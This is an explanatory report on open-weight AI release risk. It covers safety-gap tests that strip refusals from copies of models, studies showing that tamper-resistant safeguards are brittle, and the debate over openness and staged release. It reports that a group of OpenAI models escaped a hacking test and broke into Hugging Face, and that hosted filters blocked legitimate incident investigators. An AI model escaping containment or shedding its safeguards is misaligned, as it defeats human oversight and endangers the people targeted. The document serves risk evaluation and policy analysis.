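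With 1,200 questions, the university's model could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 5 points better; with 150, from 10 points worse to 12 points better. A short test can make almost any model look "no better" than its rivals because it can't detect a difference. The university should decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept, and pass the model only if the whole interval lies below that figure. It can usually narrow the interval by comparing the two models question by question.

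If testers make many altered copies of the model and report the highest score, that score will also be slightly too high, because it is probably partly due to luck. They can correct for this by retesting that copy on new questions.

### What OpenAI found

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though mostly by small margins.

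The exception was a test of finding mistakes in laboratory work, where gpt-oss clearly beat all three open-weight rivals even before OpenAI altered it. Scientists with doctorates had written the questions from procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. This result therefore deserves extra weight, and it is harder to reconcile than the others with Wallace and colleagues' conclusion that the release would add only a little biological capability.

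On the other hand, OpenAI altered its own model but not the rivals. In the notation above, it measured $D(m)$ for each rival instead of the maximum over the versions people could make from it. That maximum is probably higher than the measured score, so gpt-oss's real lead is probably smaller than the measured one.

Extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The stated 95% confidence intervals for these tests are a little too narrow because, according to a footnote, they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90% of the results.

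Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better than they did, because their datasets were small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and they did not repeat any pretraining. They also warn that small added risks can accumulate over a series of releases. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the result contributed to its decision to release the model. But the company gave enough detail for outsiders to dispute the conclusion.

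OpenAI screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for material on weapons and cut several biology datasets by about half. It did not make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that is about as good on general tests. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains.

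This result is weak evidence against the filters described earlier, although Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison mainly tests halving some biology datasets, and a model can learn most of a subject from half the texts. The filters in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment removed nearly all the documents on a narrow subject. OpenAI also did not try adding the removed documents back, which is the most obvious way to attack a filtered model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have produced further gains.

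### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar approach in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company reports that it first tested the models itself on weapons and hacking, on a broad range of misuse, and on harmful requests in 17 languages that included images and audio. It paired those multimodal requests with similar-looking harmless ones, which shows whether a model refuses too much.

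Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage. None found that the models would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models.

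Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed comparably to existing open-weight models on weapons and hacking tasks, and the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

The design is good, especially the use of outsiders with different specialities. However, the company published no scores, no budget for the retraining and no names of the models it compared, so readers can't tell whether the tests could have detected a difference of 5 points or only one of 20. Unlike OpenAI, the company describes no further training in biology or hacking. Its altered versions show what happens when someone removes the refusals, but perhaps not what a professional team could achieve.

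### Larger models have more to hide

FAR.AI has published software that lets other developers run a basic version of this test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply two results. One is the model's accuracy $a$ on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other is its compliance rate $c$, the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. If $a'$ and $c'$ are the same measures after somebody removes the safeguards, the safety gap is

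$$G = a'c' - ac.$$

They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests about biology, whatever their size. After the team removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while the models' knowledge stayed about the same. Accuracy in biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, so the gap in danger between the original and altered models widened with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. Someone who had tested only the originals would have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest.

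The product is easy to calculate but overstates the danger of weak models, because random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. A developer can correct for this by replacing $a$ with $(a - 0.25)/0.75$, which is zero for a model that guesses. The table assumes that every altered model complies 95% of the time.

| Altered model | Accuracy | Simple product | Product after removing guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
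| Filtered model that only guesses | 25% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Llama with 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With the correction, the largest Llama scores twice as high as the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as high. The correction matters even more to the university. Without it, the university's filtered model could appear to have nearly half the dangerous ability of the smallest Llama, when it has none that the test can detect.

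Neither version measures real help with a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model may agree to answer a dangerous question but answer it badly, in which case the product is too high. One of their methods for removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while another left it almost unchanged. A developer should try more than one method before concluding that an altered copy is too damaged to be useful.

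### A model with little to remove

A model's safety gap can be small because the unaltered model already complies with dangerous requests. Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Security professionals or biologists may have legitimate reasons to request some of these tasks, so the result doesn't prove that the model would agree to everything. But on tasks like these, an attacker would gain almost nothing from altering the model, so its safety gap would be close to zero. Developers should therefore report the altered model's score as well as the gap.

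CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved tasks that required combining several steps and changing approach after a failure.

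CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with jailbreak prompts. It cautions that people who host the model themselves can get around the safeguards, however well the model resists such prompts. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after the release. A government institute can still warn the public after a release, but it needs access to the model before then to influence the decision to release it.

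Strong releases like this one also raise the baseline against which other developers compare their models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models match the hacking ability of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Because the baseline keeps rising, a developer should report the date of its comparison and the absolute score, so that readers can repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

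### Claims of durability

Using a safeguard that its inventors report to be tamper-resistant may not spare a developer much of this work, because such claims have held up badly. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, was the first method robust to the rigorous attacks they considered. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* re-examined TAR and a similar method. Dombrowski and colleagues cite it as showing that both are relatively brittle, and that small changes in an attacker's training settings can be enough to remove them.

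A larger 2026 test by Hossain and colleagues supports this. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, according to how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's general ability. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, including one with TAR and one with circuit breaking.

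An average over many attacks, like the one given earlier for TAR, can hide a single attack that defeats the safeguard. Hossain and colleagues report both the worst case, which shows how much damage an attacker can do, and the average, which gives some idea of how long it would take to find a successful attack. Earlier papers also used different test questions and measures of harm, so nobody could compare their results directly. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, inventors often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best safeguards have withstood only several hundred in tests by other people.

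These results concern refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models, so their results give no reason to doubt that filtering makes knowledge harder to restore. They also found no simple rule for predicting which models best resist alteration. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot appeared to have opposite effects on resistance in Llama 3 and Qwen3, so the university can't assume that a result for its base model also holds for the finished one.

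### How often developers run these tests

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a short test of the unaltered Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

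In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which don't account for the risks that open weights add. They propose four approaches to "proportional evaluation", which matches tests to those risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none. Some companies may test more than they publish, but people who download their models can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

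In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) use a similar word for a different question: when is an evaluation worth the burden it places on the developer? They propose a three-step test that takes into account computing, staff effort and disruption to the developer's systems, according to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*. The two ideas are compatible, and Patricia Paskov and Sunishchal Dev worked on both papers. Open weights justify additional tests, but a small laboratory shouldn't have to copy a million-dollar study if a cheap one would answer the question.

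### What a small laboratory can afford

The computing for a basic test costs little. FAR.AI's toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight H100 chips, which would cost $32 an hour at the rate used above. The university's model has only 8 billion. A search as broad as that of Hossain and colleagues, with nine kinds of tampering and 40 settings for each, would take 360 runs. If each run took one chip-hour, it would cost $1,440 per model. Both toolkits are free and include harmless fine-tuning, so the university can also use them to test its requirement that medical warnings survive a hospital's changes.

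| Test on copies of the university's model | Approximate computing cost | Best place to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals, then repeat the fraud and biology tests | A few hundred dollars at most | University |
| Fine-tune on three harmless datasets, then repeat the medical questions | A few hundred dollars at most | University |
| Search 360 combinations of method and setting | $1,440 | University, with an outside adviser |
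| Fine-tune on hazardous documents that experts have chosen | About $50 per run, plus the experts' time | National institute |

The university should run these tests from cheapest to most expensive and stop when the answer is clear. If a copy without refusals scores far below existing open models of the same size on biology, and fine-tuning on proxy papers barely raises its score, an expensive study would add little. If the scores are close, the university should pay for a better test or ask for help. It should also repeat the fraud test in the national language, since published comparisons will probably cover only English and a few other widely spoken languages.

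Good staff and data will be harder to find than chips. Few universities employ both a virologist and someone skilled at attacking models, and a team that collects hazardous documents for a test creates a collection an attacker would want. A national institute is better placed to hold that collection and its test questions, and to vet the people who use them. AISI has already worked with EleutherAI on the filtering experiment and has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023.

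An institute could also fill the gap in OpenAI's study by altering the most popular open models once and keeping the results. Each small laboratory would then need to alter only its own model to make a fair comparison. In return, the university could give the institute its model's weights before release, checkpoints from partway through training and private access to the documents its filter removed. The institute could use those documents to try the attack that OpenAI left out.

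The altered copies need protection too, because a successful test produces a more dangerous model than the one the university plans to publish. OpenAI did not release its altered copies. The university should keep its own on a machine without internet access, limit who can copy them, and delete them once the institute has checked the results. The two organisations should also agree in advance on a deadline and on the institute's right to publish its findings, including a finding that the model should not be released.

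## The dispute over openness and misuse

The national institute might find that altered copies of the university's model are no more dangerous than similar models people can already download. Critics of open weights would still ask whether that standard is good enough, and supporters would ask why the university had to justify itself at all. Both sides accept that a publisher can't recall weights and that skilled users can remove safeguards. They disagree about how much harm follows, how much good openness does, and which side has to prove its case.

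The dispute intensified in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open weights on 24 July. The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now has more than 200 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Mozilla and EleutherAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

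Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal three days later in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

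Both sides have money at stake. Chip makers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Closed laboratories gain if governments hold back their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics call this regulatory capture. OpenAI signed the letter within days of that headline, so a company's position in July 2026 is not a reliable sign of which arguments are sound.

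### Scrutiny and safety research

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which they consider more secure because many people can inspect it. The comparison assumes that outsiders can see how the system works, that more inspectors find more faults, and that corrections reach users. All three assumptions are weaker for models. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, so outsiders must learn about a model mostly through experiments. They do find faults this way, but the publisher can't install a correction on other people's copies. Amodei also disputes the conclusion. He thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop.

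Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give more specific reasons why research needs open weights. Scientists need weights to study a model's internal workings. They also need the same model to remain available so that others can repeat an experiment, but companies regularly retire hosted models. Some studies require a model without safety filters. For example, a realistic simulation of how people behave online has to include toxic speech. AISI also needs weights for some of its safety research.

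Opponents of open release can reply that researchers need access but the public doesn't, and that a company could let vetted scientists study the weights on a secure server. This works well for a government institute but less well for a student, or for a critic the company has no reason to invite. Much of the research also doesn't need a frontier model. The experiments on filtering, poisoning and removable modules described earlier used models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Safety research is therefore a stronger reason to publish models like the university's than to publish the most capable ones. However, some problems, such as the widening safety gap in Llama 3, only become visible in large models.

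### Privacy, languages and control

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines never has to send patient records to an AI company, but hospitals often can't run the best models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 Mozilla report that lists 64 or more AI chips for running Moonshot's Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of a widely used index, when the leading models scored in the low 60s. A hospital that rents a large server has to trust the cloud company with its records. An 8-billion-parameter public model is much weaker, but the hospital can run it in its own building.

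Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that its developer neglected, and to their own view of how it should behave. A closed developer decides alone what its model may say to everyone, which Kapoor and colleagues regard as a serious concentration of influence over how people get information. The best counterargument they give is that open developers rarely see users' conversations, so they have less information for improving a model. The argument for openness also has a limit, because people who can change a model's values can give it malicious ones.

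In June 2026, US officials effectively barred Anthropic from offering its top model to users outside the country, and Anthropic withdrew its closed models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos entirely, according to the British accountants' institute ICAEW. Many governments then began to look for AI they could control. If they had been running models with published weights, US officials could not have cut off their access. AISI counts this permanence among the benefits of open models, since users can depend on a model that no provider can change or retire. Critics object to the same permanence because developers cannot recall a model once its weights are published.

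But publishing weights gives away a finished model, and only a few organisations can train the next one. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those. A company can also stop publishing. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted in December 2025 that Alibaba had kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. A country that wants lasting independence therefore needs to be able to train models itself. That need supports the case for public laboratories as much as the case for open weights.

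The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, goes further than most signatories. It thinks government restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security, and it worries that officials could use such restrictions to interfere with access to information. That concern is reasonable after June 2026. Cato's case is weakest on irreversible harm, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, because it treats open and closed models mainly as products with different strengths, like two operating systems, which don't carry that risk.

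### The Hugging Face break-in

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. The best evidence for this is an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent broke into some of its systems in July 2026 and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the hosts' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

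Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own closed models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Cato's article wrongly names Claude as the attacker. In this case, keeping the weights closed did not keep a dangerous system under control, and open weights helped people respond to the breach.

This is good evidence that a defender may need a model that doesn't refuse, but weaker evidence for publishing ever more capable models. Companies could exempt verified investigators from their filters, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". However, an exemption would have to be in place before the attack, and the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company. The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2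 useful to the investigators is also worrying, because the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks.

Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably differs by field, and one incident can't show who gains more overall. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. If he is right about the attacker's side, giving everyone the same model makes everyone less safe, however many of them are defenders. He says tests should settle whether this worry is justified, and the signatories offer no comparable evidence for their more general claim.

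Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2025 that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both cyber attack and defence. One of its senior technical officials has since said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

### What a publisher gives up

The case against publishing a highly capable model rests on four premises:

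1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
2. The publisher can't see misuse or stop it.
3. The publisher can't recall the model.
4. Open models soon match the closed models that people consider dangerous today.

If all four hold, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model becomes available without controls soon afterwards.

Tests of altered copies have confirmed the first premise. Most users don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their refusals. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models, and many are small, so the figure is better evidence that such models are easy to get than that they are dangerous. The best reply is that people can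 misuse hosted models too, through jailbreaks and stolen accounts. This narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because a host can block these routes.

According to CBS News, Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, and it banned and reported them. Nobody would have noticed the same requests if they had been made to a downloaded model. However, a banned user can switch to an open model, so Anthropic's monitoring protects the public only while open models are clearly worse at helping with such work.

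The second premise also has an exception. Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies that rent out open models know which models they are running, so they could do some monitoring with the developer's help. This matters more as models grow, because a person who needs 64 chips to run a model will usually have to rent them. Such monitoring would miss smaller models on home computers and large ones on servers whose owners don't check how they are used.

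### How long the delay lasts

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

| What the estimate compares | Delay |
|---|---|
| Hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Score on a general index when the weights come out, December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
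| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The first estimate is AISI's, the second is Mozilla's, and *How far behind are open models?* gives the last two. The difference between the last two suggests that open models do better on tests whose questions their developers could have seen, so public scores may understate the gap.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, made the December estimate. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, he counted the days between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

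Raschka's figures give the delay at its shortest, because it then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, 29 days after its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model and was 93 days behind. If the delay at release is $L$ days and the next advance in open models comes $g$ days later, the average delay over that period is

$$L + \frac{g}{2}.$$

With $L = 64$ and an invented $g$ of 100, the average is 114 days. That still isn't long.

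A general index may also be a poor guide to any one danger. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. AISI cautions that its own estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

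The price of running a model matters as well as its ability. AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but at that price an attacker can try many more targets.

A delay of four to seven months offers real protection against hacking but very little against a new disease. A bank can update its software in that time if it has access to the closed models that find the flaws, or can get help from someone who does. Nobody can develop, make and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus in seven months.

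### What people have done with open models

The clearest harm so far involves image generators. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity whose hash lists LAION used, reported in 2023 that offenders were downloading open image models and fine-tuning them to make sexual images of children, including known victims. The offenders worked on their own computers, where no host could refuse the request or report it. The first three premises all applied, even though the models were far from the frontier of general ability. Developers of even modest image models should take this risk seriously, but the university's text model does not add to it.

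In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said these attacks cost little largely because freely available attack software can be combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give people unauthorised access to hosted models.

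The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used closed ones, which limits what anyone can conclude about openness. If most of them bought stolen access to closed models, stricter rules on open weights would have done little. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, which still harms organisations that are slow to update their software.

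Delaying software updates is becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. This was a demonstration by researchers, so it shows that criminals could do the same but isn't evidence that they have.

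Nobody has tied an open-weight model to a catastrophe. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that this record offers little reassurance because abilities are advancing so fast. They are right that we can learn little about stronger models from a few years without a catastrophe from weak ones. But the benefits are poorly measured too. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they estimated it by analogy with open-source software and open science.

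### Does marginal risk settle the question?

Kapoor and colleagues offer the most careful method for estimating marginal risk from this sort of evidence. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a workshop at Columbia University, lists its six steps. Here are the steps for the university's most troublesome risk, scam letters in the national language.

| Step | The university's model |
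|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Foreign scammers write to the language's four million speakers |
| Assess the risk without open models | Scammers hire native speakers or use hosted chatbots |
| Assess existing defences | Banks check unusual payments, and clumsy grammar warns victims |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Native speakers compare letters from this model and its rivals |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Banks can add checks, but good grammar removes a warning sign for good |
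| State assumptions and uncertainty | Larger models may soon write the language just as well |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies hadn't measured marginal risk. This was a finding about missing evidence, and it concerned models such as Llama 2, though people have sometimes cited it as proof that open models are safe. The researchers note that the risk will change as models and defences change.

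The main objection is the one already mentioned, that small increases add up. Suppose that a rule allows any release that raises the total risk by less than 5%, and that ten releases in a row each raise it by 4%. Every one of them passes. Together they raise the risk by

$$1.04^{10} - 1 \approx 48\%.$$

A government can guard against this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. But this comparison works badly as a rule for a single developer. If other companies have already used up the allowance, it would stop the university from publishing a model that adds a tenth of a percent to the risk, with almost no gain in safety. It makes more sense to use the fixed date to decide how strict the general rules should be, and marginal risk to judge each release under those rules.

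The baseline also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with the developer. If a company withholds a model and a rival publishes a similar one $T$ months later, then withholding it prevented only the extra harm of those months. With extra harm of $h$ per month, the marginal risk of publishing is roughly

$$hT.$$

When $T$, the time until a similar model is released, is three months, the company can truthfully say that its release makes little difference. But $T$ is short because the rival reasons the same way. If all the leading developers held back, the next similar model might be years away, and together they would prevent much more harm than any of them could alone. In practice, as Özcan and colleagues describe, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

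Changes in the baseline can also support the case for openness. As organisations fix flaws in old software, a model that finds those flaws becomes less dangerous, so the total risk doesn't have to rise with every release. This is one reason why Bengio and colleagues consider such estimates so dependent on context. Their *International AI Safety Report* describes benefits and risks without recommending a policy.

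Marginal risk is therefore fairly useful for answering a single developer's question but poorly suited to the collective one. For the collective question, the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants pre-release tests that apply to everyone, which he admits would require China's agreement. Özcan and colleagues also put the burden on the developer, who they say should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks are under control. Waiting for demonstrated harm is acceptable when the damage is limited and repairable, as with most hacking, but hard to defend when the harm could be a pandemic.

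### Waiting for a warning

The writer Scott Alexander, who worries about AI takeover, declares himself neutral on open weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but act strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as an AI that hides its intentions until it can win. He predicts that criminal hacking will cause billions of dollars in damage and that governments will respond long before the internet collapses. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

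He names the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the period between the two levels lasts $w$ years, the chance of getting no warning is

$$e^{-\lambda w}.$$

With one attempt every two years and a period of one year, the chance is about 61%. With three attempts a year, it falls to 5%. These rates are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how often attempts occur. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks that hacking alone will alarm governments enough.

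A ban after the first attack also can't remove the copies people already have. The warning from that attack helps only if those copies are still far from being able to do the worst damage, even after skilled people have trained them further. Alexander's argument is also about how campaigners should use their influence, whereas a developer can hold back its own model without persuading a government.

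He also argues for patience because of the potential benefits of open weights. If AI becomes central to life, he thinks they could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and that supporters deserve the chance to show that their defences work.

### Models well behind the frontier

Most of this dispute is about models far stronger than anything a public laboratory makes. Amodei supports proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from universities, from mandatory tests. Özcan and colleagues object to treating all open weights alike, since some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. The signatories would let the university publish its model. There is therefore little disagreement about the hacking and biology risks of releasing an 8-billion-parameter public model.

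The exemption should depend on what the model can do, however, not on who made it. A dangerous model from a nonprofit would be just as easy to alter as one from a company. Trailing the frontier also limits a model's abilities only temporarily. If public models stay two years behind, in two years they will match today's best closed models. By then other open models will probably have had the same abilities for well over a year, so the marginal risk may still be small. But a public laboratory that relies on this reasoning should check that it holds for every release.

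Weaker models bring smaller benefits as well, because fewer people choose them. A company that wants the best open model for writing software will probably download a Chinese one. Weaker models can still provide the benefits that don't require frontier ability: research that others can repeat, a translator that a court can run on its own machine, and decent service in a language that companies neglect. For these purposes, the university's model might be the best one available.

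### What open data adds

Many of the benefits that supporters claim for open weights also depend on access to the training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists can't trace how a model picked up a bias, or whether it strengthened one, unless they can compare the model with the data. Weights reveal little about where the text came from or who prepared it.

Few of the companies that defend openness publish any of this. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September report, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The signatories' case for transparency therefore applies much better to Apertus and OLMo than to most models the signatories' own companies publish.

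Open data adds little to the risk of misuse, as long as the developer doesn't reveal which documents its filter removed. Someone could in principle take the university's corpus and code, put the hazardous biology back and train a new model without the filter. At the rates given earlier, pretraining a model of about this size costs about $80,000, while a fine-tuning attack on the published weights costs about $50 in computing. The attacker has to find the hazardous documents in both cases, so almost nobody would choose to pretrain a new model.

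The main dangers of an open corpus, such as exposed personal details and illegal content, exist without any model, so the university has to deal with them even if it never releases the weights.

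## Choosing how to release the model and looking after it afterwards

Once the university has tested its model and altered copies of it, it must decide who gets the weights and when. It can start with reversible steps, such as offering the model through its own website and letting selected people fine-tune or inspect it there. It can publish the weights later or not at all, but it cannot undo publication.

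### Zones and stages

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. A green model is safe enough to publish in full because the risk is acceptable for both the model itself and the versions other people may make from it, including uncensored ones. A yellow model is tolerable only with extra safeguards, so its developer restricts or stages access. A red model has crossed a threshold in a domain such as biology or hacking, so its developer suspends the release.

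A company that hosts a model can keep it in the yellow zone for years. An open-weight developer gives up control when it publishes, so with a yellow model it is mostly waiting for the model to become green, either because the developer removes a capability or because society becomes better able to cope with it. Tse and colleagues give no numbers for the borders between zones, so a developer has to base them on its own requirements.

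Thinking Machines proposes a series of stages for the waiting period.

| Stage | What it is for | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access for defenders | They find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model | Monitor, screen and withdraw |
| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | They build tools that detect and block attacks | Monitor training and close accounts |
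| Access to the weights for vetted researchers | They study how the model fails and what it can do at worst | Choose the researchers |
| Monitored access for the public | The developer sees how people misuse the model | Monitor, screen and withdraw |
| Open weights | Anyone can run, study and change the model | Publish warnings and corrections |

The company does not treat this as a fixed sequence that must end with open weights. It admits that it hasn't settled which evidence should justify each step, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure whether society is ready. It has a commercial reason to recommend the hosted fine-tuning stage because it sells such a service, Tinker. But that stage does give users much of the benefit of open weights while the host can still withdraw access.

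Casper and colleagues expect developers to leave fine-tuning data largely unrestricted at this point, so that they can see what people would do with the model. This should reveal misuse by careless or impatient people, but a patient criminal who knows that the weights will soon be released has little reason to misuse the model on a monitored server first.

A quiet trial also proves less than it seems to. If none of $n$ users does anything seriously harmful, the highest rate of harmful users that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves

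$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 5,000 users, $p$ is 0.06%. Among 100,000 people who later download the model, that rate would mean 60 people, even if the downloaders were no worse than the trial users.

The university could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on a server, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, at least in small models, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. The university would do better to host the whole model until it is ready to publish.

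### How Z.AI staged GLM-5.3

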